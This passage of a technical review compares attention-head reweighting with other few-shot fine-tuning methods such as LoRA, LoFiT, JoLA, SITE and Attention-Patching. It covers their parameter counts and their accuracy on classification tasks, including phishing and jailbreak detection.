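The LoRA count assumes that LoRA adapts only $W_Q$ and $W_V$, which Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives as typical defaults. The (IA)³ count is based on the layers that Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* recommends. LoRA trains 208 times as many parameters as AHR, and (IA)³ trains 288 times as many as AHR.

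AHR can nevertheless make changes that the other two methods cannot. Rescaling one head changes all 64 rows of its block of $W_O$. This change generally has rank 64, so rank-1 LoRA cannot produce it. Llama-3.2-1B has only eight sets of keys and values, each shared by four heads, so (IA)³ cannot rescale the output of one head without rescaling the other three. In GPT2-XL, every head has its own values, so (IA)³ can reproduce any AHR solution by multiplying all 64 of a head's value coordinates by the same factor.

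### Why so few numbers limit overfitting

A model overfits when it learns patterns that hold only in its training examples. Suppose all the phishing addresses in a sample of ten happen to contain a digit. LoRA can alter $W_Q$ until some head attends to digits. AHR can learn this pattern only if a head already responds to digits and its output already affects the label. Even then, the head weight applies to every token of every text, so raising it to suit one training example also changes the model's answers to the others.

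The number of parameters only partly explains this protection. Ten examples are far fewer than 512 weights, so if the heads respond differently enough to the ten texts, some combination of weights could produce almost any set of ten labels, including wrong ones. But such a combination might need very large weights, which AHR discourages by starting from zero, taking a limited number of steps and penalising size. Cross-validation sets how strong these restraints are.

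Training fewer parameters also doesn't guarantee better results. Liu and colleagues compared (IA)³ with nine other PEFT methods on a 3-billion-parameter model, using 20 to 70 examples per task. Only (IA)³ beat training the whole model, and some methods that trained fewer parameters did considerably worse.

A more extreme case is TinyLoRA, the method introduced in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). It trains a handful of numbers that scale fixed random matrices, and can share those numbers across the whole network. Before training, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters solved 76% of a set of school mathematics problems. Training 13 numbers with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct final answers, raised this to 91%. Supervised training on written solutions raised it to only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

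Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training needs more parameters because the model has to absorb every detail of a written solution, including wording that has nothing to do with getting the answer right. AHR also uses supervised training, but a classification label such as Phishing has no such details. With two possible labels, ten examples contain at most ten bits of information about the answers. If this explanation is right, very few parameters could be enough for classification. By the same reasoning, AHR's advantage should shrink as the number of examples grows, and Oikarinen and colleagues do find that other methods overtake it with about 300 examples or more.

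### What AHR takes for granted

In the two-head example, a third head that added (0.3, 0.3) would support both labels equally, so changing its weight would not change the score. More generally, AHR can strengthen, weaken or reverse each head's output, but if no head's output distinguishes phishing addresses from legitimate ones, no set of weights will make the model do so.

Reweighting one head can change what later heads do, so the limit is less strict than it sounds. In GPT-2 small, for example, increasing the weights on the S-Inhibition Heads should push the attention of the Name Mover Heads further from the repeated name. But the Name Mover Heads would still apply the same matrices to their new input.

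AHR also depends on heads being different from each other. If all 32 heads in a layer wrote the same vector $v(z)$, the layer's output would be

$$\sum_{m=1}^{32}(1+\beta_m)\,v(z) = \left(32 + \sum_{m=1}^{32}\beta_m\right)v(z),$$

and 32 weights would do no more than one. The more the heads differ, the more distinct changes the weights can make.

AHR also works well only if heads are fairly specialised, because a single weight scales everything a head does, and many heads do several things. If the head that best recognises phishing also helps to produce grammatical sentences, increasing its weight changes both. This matters little when the whole output is one of two words. In early tests, Oikarinen and colleagues found AHR more effective for tasks with simple outputs, such as classification, and they suspect it is less suited to tasks that need fine control over the text.

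## How much does this help when examples are scarce?

With ten labelled examples, AHR classifies text more accurately on average than the three other PEFT methods that Oikarinen and colleagues tested. The lead shrinks as the training set grows and is gone by 100 examples. In the two strongest of their four models, AHR with ten examples also does slightly worse than putting the same examples in the prompt without any training.

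### The lead over other training methods

The four models are GPT2-XL (2019), the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. In three of the six datasets, the model sorts film reviews by sentiment, news by topic and short personal statements by emotion. In the other three, it has to recognise phishing addresses, toxic statements about groups of people, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety rules. Oikarinen and colleagues used training sets of 10 to 100 examples and ran every experiment with ten random seeds. The table gives average accuracy over all 24 combinations of model and dataset.

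| Method | 10 examples | 30 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHR | 74.95% | 79.83% | 82.68% |
| AdaLoRA | 71.22% | 77.47% | 82.70% |
| LoRA | 68.27% | 77.32% | 83.05% |
| (IA)³ | 67.88% | 77.83% | 81.27% |

Going from 10 to 100 examples adds 7.7 percentage points for AHR and 14.8 for LoRA. AHR's smaller gain fits the limited range of changes it can make. LoRA's lead at 100 examples is too small to mean much, but Oikarinen and colleagues report that other methods outperform AHR at about 300 examples and above.

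The averages also hide large differences between tasks. This is how the methods compare at ten examples, averaged over the four models:

| Task | Labels | AHR | AdaLoRA | LoRA | (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 91.0% | 87.4% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| News topics | 4 | 76.5% | 76.6% | 78.2% | 75.7% |
| Emotions | 6 | 50.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| Phishing addresses | 2 | 79.4% | 73.6% | 66.8% | 60.5% |
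| Toxic statements | 2 | 72.8% | 64.8% | 56.9% | 59.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 2 | 79.7% | 72.3% | 69.6% | 72.9% |

AHR beats LoRA by 12.6 points on phishing and 10.1 on jailbreaks, the two security tasks that Oikarinen and colleagues emphasise. Across the six datasets, it leads only on the four with two labels, but six is too few to show that the number of labels is the reason.

Prompt format matters more than the choice of method. In-context fine-tuning raised accuracy by about ten points for every method Oikarinen and colleagues tried, while AHR and LoRA differed by 6.7 points at ten examples. The ten-point gain agrees with Bornschein and colleagues' results.

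Much of AHR's flexibility may also be unnecessary. On phishing addresses with Llama-3.2-1B and 100 training examples, changing the weight of one head out of 512 improved accuracy by about two points, and changing the weights of five improved it by about four.

### Failed runs behind the averages

On toxic statements with Qwen3-8B and ten examples, AHR reached 82.9% and LoRA 37.8%. Random guessing between the two labels would have beaten LoRA. Oikarinen and colleagues report an uncertainty of ±12.2 points for LoRA and ±0.7 for AHR. Most likely, some LoRA runs went well while others damaged the model so badly that it stopped answering with either label.

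This one result accounts for 1.9 of the 6.7 points between the two methods' averages. The median gap over the 24 combinations is 3.5 points, and LoRA is ahead in six of them. (IA)³ has similar failures. On phishing addresses with Llama-3.2-3B, it averaged 53.1% with an uncertainty of ±13.7, while AHR scored 87.0% (±1.1).

More data did not reliably prevent such failures. When Oikarinen and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama-3.2-3B to recognise jailbreaks, accuracy was 90.0% with 20 examples, 76.7% with 30 and 92.6% with 50. Extra examples should not make a method that much worse, so a few bad runs probably caused the dip. AHR's uncertainty is at most about 4.5 points across all models, datasets and training sets, while each of the other three methods reaches 12 or more in at least one case.

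The failures may be due to the training settings as much as to the methods. A learning rate that is too high can ruin a model's performance within a few steps, and Oikarinen and colleagues searched only a coarse set of fairly high rates. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA with nine newer variants on four models, trying a wide range of learning rates for each. With tuned rates, the best results of all ten methods were within 1 to 2% of each other. Of the 64 earlier studies they examined, fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. They did not test AHR, and their training sets contained at least 15,000 examples, so their result is a reason for caution but not direct evidence about training on ten examples.

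The learning rate can also determine whether full fine-tuning outperforms LoRA. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained two 400-million-parameter models to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning on labels alone gave accuracies 2 to 3 points higher than LoRA. The gap closed in the one model for which they chose both learning rates by the same search. They had about 29,000 training examples and a separate validation set for the search.

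There is some independent evidence that LoRA struggles with so little data. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation*, Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma 3 4B to label each word with its part of speech. LoRA learned poorly from 16 examples but much better from 64, whereas training the whole model worked with as few as 16. However, they deliberately used common default settings for LoRA, so their experiment also does not show what a well-tuned LoRA could do.

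Better tuning would probably narrow AHR's lead. But ten labelled examples provide very little to tune with, as Perez and colleagues' results on cross-validation suggest. A method that rarely fails with roughly chosen settings is useful then, even if a carefully tuned rival could match it.

### Training compared with prompting

The main comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues leaves out plain in-context learning, but their detailed results include it. Averaging over the six datasets gives a different picture for each model:

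| Model | Prompting, 10 examples | AHR, 10 examples | AHR's lead | Prompting, 100 examples | AHR, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54.5% | 63.7% | +9.2 | – | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.3% | 74.7% | +3.4 | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.0% | 79.6% | −0.4 | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2% | 81.8% | −1.4 | 85.1% | 85.6% |

With ten examples, AHR beats prompting on five of the six datasets for both GPT2-XL and Llama-3.2-1B, while prompting is ahead on five of the six for both Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. The Llama-3.2-3B results are close to a tie, since three of the six differences are under half a point. Prompting has a clearer lead on Qwen3-8B, where it beats AHR by 4.4 points on emotions and 3.4 on jailbreaks.

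Prompting also beats LoRA, AdaLoRA and (IA)³ on average in all three of the newer models at this size. So AHR leads those methods in the larger models mostly because they harm a model that was already doing well. On phishing addresses with Qwen3-8B, for example, AHR is 12.8 points better than LoRA but 0.2 points worse than prompting the untrained model with the same ten examples.

GPT2-XL gains so much because it is poor at learning from a prompt. When prompted, it classified phishing addresses with 50.8% accuracy, about as well as guessing. Prompting beat AHR only on toxic statements, and even there the model may not have learned from the examples. Its accuracy was 61.1% with 10 examples and 60.9% with both 15 and 20, and barely varied between seeds, which suggests that it gave nearly every text the same label. GPT2-XL also has a context window of only 1,024 tokens, so only 10 to 30 examples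 fit in the prompt, depending on the dataset, whereas AHR could train on all 100.

With 100 examples, AHR is slightly ahead on average in the other three models too, but this depends on the emotions dataset. There, going from 10 to 100 examples raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 11.2 points with AHR and by 2.3 with prompting. Without this dataset, prompting leads by 0.9 points in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.2 in Qwen3-8B. On jailbreaks, both Llama models reached about 97% with 100 examples in the prompt, which none of the four training methods matched.

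The trend suggests that AHR will help stronger models less, at least with only ten examples. A model that already extracts most of the useful information from its prompt has little to gain from changes to its head weights, and ten examples are a noisy basis for making them. But four models from three families are a small sample, and the strongest has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. The emotion results also show that training can still help on some tasks after gains from prompting have levelled off.

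Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026) later found a similar pattern with different methods in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, which tested five models on 12 classification datasets, including the same film reviews and news topics. In the three models of their main comparison, prompting beat LoRA on average, by 78.6% to 77.1% in Llama-3.2-3B, 87.9% to 86.9% in Gemma 2 27B and 68.5% to 62.8% in a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters. Their method changes the output matrices of the attention layers to imitate the effect of examples in the prompt. It beat prompting by about two points in the Llama and Qwen models but scored 0.6 points lower in Gemma. They did not test AHR.

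Computation matters as well as accuracy, and longer prompts require more of it. For school mathematics questions in Llama-3.2-3B, Woo and colleagues estimate that including about 1,000 tokens of examples takes ten times as much computation as the question alone, and 16,000 tokens takes 269 times as much. Storing and reusing the intermediate results for the examples avoids much of this extra computation. AHR trains on prompts of ten examples, so a model adapted with 100 need not reread all of them for every new text. Where prompting and AHR are equally accurate, someone with many texts to classify might therefore prefer AHR.

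### Side effects on other tasks

Training on one task can make a model worse at others. Oikarinen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on phishing addresses, then tested it on film reviews, news topics and emotions. They compared it with the original model given ten examples in its prompt. After training on ten phishing examples, every method except AHR made the model considerably worse, both at recognising phishing and at the other three tasks. With 30 examples, most methods improved on phishing but lost some accuracy elsewhere. AHR slightly improved accuracy on the other tasks.

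This is encouraging, but the test covers one small model and one training task. The other three tasks use the same kind of prompt and also require a label as the answer. If the new head weights make the model better at reading labelled examples in general, its scores would rise on all three, but those scores don't measure whether it can still write an essay or recall a fact.

Bohnet and colleagues used a more demanding test, with factual questions unrelated to the training task. After they trained all of Gemma 3 4B on 64 examples of part-of-speech tagging, its accuracy on these questions fell to zero. With LoRA, accuracy remained stable after training on 64 examples but fell below 20% with 512. Nobody seems to have run such a test on AHR.

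The nearest evidence comes from *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a related method that scales the outputs of selected heads to make chat models refuse jailbreaks. With 30 training prompts, the method left the average score of five models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, unchanged at 57.7%. LoRA, trained on the same prompts, reduced it to 41.8%, even though half of the prompts were harmless and the researchers trained the models under both methods to keep their original answers to those.

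### Tasks beyond classification

All the accuracy results for AHR come from tasks with two to six possible answers. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that it is less suited to tasks needing fine control over the output, but they report no systematic test of this. The most useful test would be on tasks where prompting fails. Bohnet and colleagues found that prompting with 64 examples was the best method for several ways of labelling words, but LoRA and full fine-tuning were far better at planning problems such as rearranging blocks into a required order. A planning answer is a sequence of dependent steps, and it is an open question whether rescaling existing heads could improve it.

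No independent replication of AHR seems to have appeared by December 2026. Obidov and colleagues come closest to testing the same operation on free text, since one version of their method multiplies each selected head's whole output by a fixed number. Without any defence, their five models rejected 71.2% of attacks on average. Fixed factors on a fifth of the heads, learned from 30 prompts, raised this to 82.9%. Letting the factors change with the text raised it to 96.6%, so fixed factors achieved less than half of the improvement possible with the same heads. Refusing a request is a fairly simple choice, even when the model expresses it in free text, so this result is weak evidence about tasks in which the wording or reasoning has to be right throughout.

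## How do other methods choose and adjust heads?

AHR gives every head one factor, which scales that head's whole output. Other methods select a subset of heads, add vectors to their outputs, or replace those outputs with ones saved from a few-shot prompt. These choices affect accuracy and determine whether the learned numbers are evidence of which heads matter.

### Scaling to choose heads, offsets to change them

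Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LOFIT*, used scaling only to find the heads worth changing. Let $r_m$ be the output of head $m$ before multiplication by its output matrix $W_O^{(m)}$. Their method, LoFiT, has three steps:

1. Give every head a vector of factors $s_m$, one for each coordinate of its output, and replace $r_m$ with $(1+s_m)\odot r_m$. Train these factors on the task with an L1 penalty.
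2. Rank the heads by the length of $s_m$, keep the top $K$ and discard the factors.
3. Train an offset $v_m$ for each of the $K$ heads, so that its output becomes $r_m + v_m$ at every token.

In Llama 2 7B, $K$ was 32 of 1,024 heads, about 3%. The main tests used three datasets with 134 to 326 training examples: questions that invite common misconceptions, puzzles about family relations, and questions that follow from an invented fact. Llama 2 7B's average score rose from 38.8% to 74.3%. Two earlier methods compute their offsets from the model's activations without training them, and the better of the two reached 53.8%.

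Yin and colleagues tested how much the choice of heads mattered by training offsets on the same number of heads chosen in other ways. Over three models and the three datasets, LoFiT's heads averaged 73.4% and random heads 69.4%. The untrained models averaged 38.5%, so random heads provided almost nine tenths of LoFiT's improvement. Choosing heads by the size of a trained offset gave 69.9%, barely better than choosing them at random. Scaling therefore seems to be a better guide than offset size for choosing heads. Yin and colleagues suggest that scaling overfits less because it can only strengthen or weaken what a head already produces.

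The algebra helps to explain why random heads do so well. With an offset, head $m$ adds

$$(r_m + v_m)W_O^{(m)} = r_m W_O^{(m)} + v_m W_O^{(m)}$$

to the residual stream. The last term is the same for every token of every text, and the offsets of all chosen heads in a layer merge into one constant vector. The choice of head determines the layer and the directions that this vector can take, but the vector does not depend on what the head detects.

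The choice of heads still mattered on two of the three datasets. Offsets on heads chosen for a different task scored up to ten percentage points lower on the questions about misconceptions, and in Llama 2 13B they sometimes did worse than offsets on random heads. On the family puzzles, which are easier, heads chosen for another task worked about as well as heads chosen for the puzzles.

Using 10% of heads, LoFiT performed about as well as LoRA. It averaged 74.1% to LoRA's 72.6% in Llama 2 7B, and 75.9% to LoRA's 77.1% in Gemma 7B. LoFiT trained about 12,000 offsets, while LoRA trained millions of parameters. LoFiT beat LoRA on both datasets that Yin and colleagues tested with 100 examples or fewer.

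### Choosing and editing heads in one run

Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, object to choosing heads and training offsets in separate stages. LoFiT requires the user to set $K$ by hand and fixes the choice of heads before training the offsets. It also ranks heads using scaling but edits them with offsets, and a head that responds well to scaling may not be a good place for an offset.

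Their method, JoLA, trains both operations together and gives each a gate between 0 and 1:

$$r_m' = (1 + g_m\, s_m)\odot r_m + g'_m\, v_m .$$

JoLA uses the same kind of gates that Voita and colleagues used to prune translation models, and its loss also includes a penalty on the expected number of open gates. In the pruning experiments, a closed gate removed the head, but in JoLA it leaves the head unchanged, so a head with both gates closed may still be essential to the task.

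Lai and colleagues trained on 200 examples per task and tested 26 tasks. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Commonsense questions (8 tasks) | Multiple-choice exam (14 subjects) | Text generation, BLEU (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.7% | 40.0% | 12.6 |
| LoRA | 66.6% | 42.1% | 13.3 |
| LoFiT | 56.2% | 27.8% | 11.9 |
| JoLA | 70.6% | 47.0% | 17.1 |

LoFiT, which had matched LoRA in the experiments of Yin and colleagues, did worse here than no training on two of the three groups. The tasks and the scoring both differed. Lai and colleagues averaged each method's results over five hyperparameter settings, which penalises methods that need careful tuning. The table is therefore stronger evidence that JoLA is robust to the choice of hyperparameters than that its best results beat those of other methods.

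Some of JoLA's gains also come from getting the model to answer in the expected form. On a commonsense task with two options, Llama-3.2-1B scored 2.5% before training. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must usually have written something other than one of the options. LoRA raised the score to 29.1% and JoLA to 49.3%, about what guessing would give, so JoLA apparently taught this model only the format of the task. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the score rose from 29.8% to 70.3%, which requires choosing correctly more often than guessing would.

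Lai and colleagues found that performance fell when they removed the gates or made scaling and offset share one gate. When they tested each operation alone, offsets helped more than scaling. This may not count against AHR, which only scales, because their scaling changes each coordinate of a head's output separately and so has many more ways to overfit than AHR's single factor per head.

### Replacing a head's output with a stored one

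Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, took their edits from in-context learning itself. Their method, SITE, starts by running the model on $M$ few-shot prompts, normally 50 prompts with ten solved examples each. For every head it stores the average output at the final token:

$$\bar r_m = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_m(p_j).$$

Todd and colleagues computed the same kind of average, then summed the averages of a few heads into one function vector. SITE instead keeps a separate average for each head and puts it back in the place it came from. When the model receives a question without examples, each head's output at the final token becomes a mixture of its own output and the stored one:

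$$r_m \leftarrow (1-\alpha_m)\, r_m + \alpha_m\, \bar r_m, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_m \le 1.$$

If a head's own output is (0.2, 0.6), its stored output is (1.0, 0.2) and $\alpha_m$ is 0.75, the mixture is (0.8, 0.3). When $\alpha_m$ is 0, the head works as usual. When it is 1, the head always outputs its stored value, whatever the question.

The method trains only the mixing values, of which there are 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each starts at 0.5, and 400 steps of gradient descent adjust them to make the right answers more likely on questions given without examples. There is no penalty on their size. When the method is used, the replacement happens once, at the last token of the prompt, and the model then writes its answer without further changes.

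Park and colleagues tested SITE on three harder benchmarks and on 57 simple tasks that Todd and colleagues collected for their work on function vectors. The last column of the table shows a control in which random vectors replaced the stored outputs and only the mixing values were trained.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Ten examples in the prompt | LoRA | SITE | SITE with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
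| Function-vector tasks (57) | 76.8% | 86.8% | 90.0% | 82.9% |
| Whether one statement follows from another (3) | 44.0% | 45.8% | 47.3% | 40.8% |
| Multiple-choice exam (14) | 36.5% | 41.0% | 38.8% | 34.4% |
| Difficult reasoning (27) | 47.2% | 60.4% | 58.0% | 50.5% |

On the simple tasks, SITE beat ten-example prompting by 10 to 14 percentage points in each of 12 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The comparison is uneven because the prompt contains ten examples, while SITE could use each task's whole training set. Park and colleagues write that 30 to 50 labelled examples are usually enough, but they do not test this in their main experiments.

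The gains are also concentrated in tasks that models struggle to learn from ten examples. In Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 98.1% at picking the middle word of five, and from 30.5% to 96.7% at picking the alphabetically first of five. Accuracy barely changed for translation into French (85.5% and 85.6%) and was 92.9% with both methods for naming capitals. On ordinary classification tasks with 25 examples per class, Woo and colleagues found no consistent advantage. Compared with prompting, SITE scored 0.7 points lower in Llama-3.2-3B, 2.8 points lower in Gemma 2 27B and 0.9 points higher in the small Qwen model.

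Without examples or training, Llama-3.1-8B solved 9.9% of the simple tasks. Surprisingly, a control using random vectors with trained mixing values raised this to 82.9%, which is higher than the score with ten real examples in the prompt. Most of the improvement therefore does not need the information in the stored outputs. Park and colleagues liken the random vectors to trained offsets, since the mixing values control how much of each vector enters the stream. Raising $\alpha_m$ also shrinks the head's own output to $(1-\alpha_m)r_m$, just as AHR does with a $\beta_m$ of $-\alpha_m$, so some of the 82.9% may come from weakening heads that hurt performance. A control with zeros in place of the random vectors would separate the two effects.

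### Patching with the selected heads

After training, most mixing values are close to 0 or 1, so Park and colleagues split the heads into two groups at 0.5 and patched one group at a time, replacing the outputs of all its heads with the stored ones. On the 57 simple tasks, patching the high-value heads raised accuracy from 9.9% to 88.9%, while patching the low-value heads lowered it to 3.7%. The pattern was the same on the harder benchmarks, including the multiple-choice exam, where accuracy rose from 18.0% to 37.8% with the high-value heads patched and fell to 7.5% with the low-value ones patched.

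So where the stored outputs are inserted matters a great deal. The drop after patching low-value heads also shows that a head with a low value can still be useful. Some of these heads probably extract information from the question, and that information is lost when a stored average from other questions replaces their output.

Park and colleagues then used one task's questions and stored outputs but patched the heads selected for a different task. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

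| Task | Its own heads | Heads from a similar task | Heads that did worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the adjective from five words | 94.3% | 96.7% (adjective from three) | 3.3% (verb from three) |
| Pick the verb from five words | 98.1% | 98.6% (verb from three) | 1.0% (adjective from three) |
| Pick the alphabetically first of five | 84.8% | 42.4% (first of three) | 5.7% (last of five) |
| Pick the alphabetically last of five | 39.0% | 31.4% (last of three) | 0.0% (first of five) |
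| Translate English into French | 81.2% | 80.7% (into German) | 34.0% (name a musician's instrument) |

Heads selected for one task usually also work for a similar task. This is clearest in translation, where the heads selected for French, German and Spanish are almost interchangeable. Larger models gave broadly similar results. Park and colleagues conclude that similar tasks share important heads and dissimilar tasks do not.

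However, the selections that fail worst often come from opposite tasks rather than unrelated ones. Heads selected for picking verbs gave 3.3% on picking adjectives, whereas heads selected for picking an animal from a list of objects gave 78.6%. Yet the verb and adjective tasks have the same format and require the same kind of knowledge, so they should use mostly the same heads.

In the version with three words, one word is an adjective and the other two are verbs, so guessing would be right a third of the time. With heads selected for picking verbs, accuracy was 1.0%, so something steered the model away from the adjective, presumably towards the verbs. The stored outputs came from prompts about adjectives, so the instruction to pick verbs must have come from the selection of heads. A pattern of 1,024 trained values can evidently encode a task, not just locate one, which would also explain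 why random vectors work. The transfer results therefore show that a selection is specific to its task, but not that each head in it has a function specific to that task.

### Why half of all heads count as high

For a typical task, about half of the 1,024 heads have a mixing value above 0.5. This seems to conflict with sparse specialisation, the idea that a task relies mostly on a few heads. Todd and colleagues needed only ten heads for their function vectors in GPT-J, and Hu and colleagues ended up with 33 of 1,024 for adding a constant in a model from the same family.

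The difference probably comes from the training. Hu and colleagues penalised every coefficient, so a head kept a high one only if it helped enough to outweigh the penalty. SITE has no such penalty and starts every head's value at 0.5, so the value for a head that makes almost no difference is as likely to drift up as down. The optimiser, Adam, also divides each gradient by its own recent size, so the value for a head whose replacement helps slightly but consistently can move about as fast as the value for one whose replacement helps a lot. After 400 large steps, both may be close to 1. A value above 0.5 therefore shows that the stored output was better than the head's own, but not by how much.

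Half of all heads can therefore have high values whether the task relies almost entirely on a handful of heads or on many. Another of Park and colleagues' experiments suggests that the useful heads are somewhat spread out. When they limited SITE to the first ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B, it still scored 81.5% on the simple tasks. Limiting it to the next 11 layers gave 84.9%, while the last 11 gave only 44.4%. Neither of the first two groups is indispensable, so a high value does not mean that the task needs that head. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to apply pressure to the values of heads that make no difference, as Causal Head Gating (2025) does with its gates.

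### Fitting an edit by regression

The methods so far adjust their numbers by gradient descent on the right answers. Attention-Patching, the method of Woo and colleagues, instead calculates directly how examples in a prompt change the output of each attention layer. The procedure runs the model twice on each of a set of questions with their answers, once with a fixed set of examples in front and once without. At every layer it records two things for each token of the question and answer:

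- $Z$, the outputs of all heads side by side in the run without examples;
- $\Delta O$, the difference that the examples make to what the attention layer adds to the stream.

It then looks for a matrix $\Delta W$ and an offset $b$ that predict the second from the first. For $N$ tokens, they minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\left\lVert Z\,\Delta W + \mathbf{1}b^{\top} - \Delta O \right\rVert^2 + \rho\,\lVert \Delta W\rVert^2 .$$

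This is ridge regression, ordinary least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. It has an exact solution:

$$\Delta W = \left(\bar Z^{\top}\bar Z + N\rho I\right)^{-1}\bar Z^{\top}\,\overline{\Delta O},$$

where the bars mean that the column averages have been subtracted. With a single coordinate and two tokens, suppose the centred values in $Z$ are −1 and 1, and the examples change the output by −0.5 and 0.5. Least squares gives a coefficient of 1/2. With $\rho$ at 0.5, ridge regression gives $1/(2+1)$, or 1/3, which fits these two tokens less closely but is less sensitive to noise. The last step adds $\Delta W$ to the layer's output matrix, multiplied by an overall strength, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

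AHR makes a very restricted edit of the same kind. It changes the output matrix of head $m$ by $\beta_m W_O^{(m)}$, whereas Attention-Patching can change the matrix in any way. In Llama-3.2-3B, Attention-Patching fits about 9.4 million coefficients per layer from 25 examples per class. It can fit this many from so few examples because every token supplies thousands of target numbers, not just a label per example, and the penalty constrains what these targets leave undetermined.

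Attention-Patching beat SITE on average in all three models of the main comparison, by 80.7% to 77.9% in Llama-3.2-3B, 87.3% to 85.1% in Gemma 2 27B and 70.4% to 69.4% in the small Qwen model. The gap was much larger in a Korean translation task with 32 training examples. On a standard measure of translation quality, Llama-3.2-3B scored 47 without training, about 57 with SITE, 76.5 with Attention-Patching and about 79 with many examples in the prompt. Attention-Patching may work better on longer answers because it affects every token the model generates, while SITE intervenes at only one. On school mathematics, the two methods scored nearly the same, at 69.4% and 70.3%.

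Woo and colleagues also tested the two parts of the edit separately in Llama-3.2-3B. With only the matrix, accuracy on the 12 classification tasks was 80.6%, almost the same as with both parts. With only the offset, it was 72.8%, slightly below the unedited model's 73.5%. Lai and colleagues, by contrast, had found that offsets help more than scaling. But Woo and colleagues' offset is the average effect of the examples, whereas JoLA trains its offset to produce right answers. Their matrix is also far more flexible than JoLA's scaling, since it can turn one head's output into a very different vector. Woo and colleagues' result still suggests that much of what examples contribute depends on the question, so no constant vector can reproduce it. AHR's changes also depend on the question, because they multiply what the head computes from it.

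Ranking heads by the size of their blocks in $\Delta W$ would be misleading. A large block means that the head's output helps to predict the effect of the examples, but the head may not cause that effect. If several heads have similar outputs, ridge regression also spreads the coefficients among them, so each looks less important than it would alone.

### Training heads to attend to the right labels

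All of these edits act on a head's output. *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning* (Cho, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, Attention Behavior Fine-Tuning (ABFT), that instead changes where heads attend. ABFT is based on the assumption that in few-shot classification certain heads copy labels from the examples to the answer, so a head that attends mostly to examples labelled Negative makes the model more likely to answer Negative. ABFT trains these heads to attend to examples with the right label, using a loss that is not computed from the model's answer.

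For each prompt, the method first decides which heads to train. A head qualifies if the attention weights from the final token to the $k$ labels in the prompt add up to more than $k/(k+\log n)$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. With four examples and 100 tokens, the threshold is about 0.46. Each qualifying head then contributes the loss

$$c_-\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{wrong labels}} a_i \;+\; c_+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{right labels}} (1-a_i),$$

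where $a_i$ is the attention weight on label $i$. Take a head with a total weight of 0.5 on wrong labels and 0.2 on the only right one. With $c_-$ at 0.5 and $c_+$ at 1, the initial settings, its loss is 0.25 + 0.80 = 1.05. Moving 0.3 of the weight from the wrong labels to the right one lowers the loss to 0.60. The training changes only the query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

The term that penalises attention to wrong labels reduces the number of heads that pass the threshold, and the term that rewards attention to right ones increases it. The method therefore adjusts $c_-$ during training to keep that number steady.

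With 512 training examples, ABFT raised average accuracy on eight classification datasets from 66.6% to 80.2% in Llama 3 8B and from 50.1% to 67.7% in GPT2-XL. In four larger or compressed models, Cho and colleagues compared it with LoRA trained on the answers with the usual loss. The usual loss gave higher accuracy in all four, by 0.05 to 5.8 percentage points, but took more than twice as long. It also reduced accuracy more on datasets outside the training task. In a compressed Llama 3 8B, that accuracy fell from 66.0% to 61.7%, compared with 64.3% for ABFT.

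It is less clear that choosing the heads matters. Cho and colleagues applied the loss to every head, which also meant switching off the automatic adjustment of $c_-$. Accuracy in Llama 3 8B was 70.4%, compared with 80.1% when they switched off only the adjustment. But the drop was only 1.3 points in Falcon3 7B, and there was no drop in a 15-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

Cho and colleagues call the trained heads induction heads and take the results to support the view that in-context learning depends on induction. Like Yang and colleagues, however, they identify induction heads by attention to labels, so some of these heads may be FV heads. Copying labels also works in classification, whether or not the untrained model relied on it. When no example had the right label, the trained model's label-attending heads were almost inactive, yet the model did better than with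 no examples, which suggests that it used more than copying.

### What the learned numbers mean

The five methods differ widely in what they train, and none was designed to give each head a score that can be compared across the whole model.

| Method | What it learns | Training data | Can its numbers be read as head importance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoFiT | Scaling vectors to choose heads, then an offset for each chosen head | 134 to 326 examples in the main tests, up to 500 in others | Partly. The size of the scaling picks better heads than chance, but random heads do nearly as well |
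| JoLA | Two gates, a scaling vector and an offset for each head | 200 examples per task | Partly. Open gates show which heads were edited, but a closed gate does not mean the task can do without the head |
| SITE | One mixing value for each head | Each task's training set; 30 to 50 examples are said to be enough | Only for groups of heads. A value shows whether replacing the head helped, not how much |
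| Attention-Patching | One matrix and one offset for each layer | 25 examples per class, or 32 for generating text | No. The coefficients measure prediction, not cause |
| ABFT | Changes to the query and key matrices | 512 examples | No. It gives no number for a head, only a pass or fail on each prompt |

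## What do the learned weights say about in-context learning?

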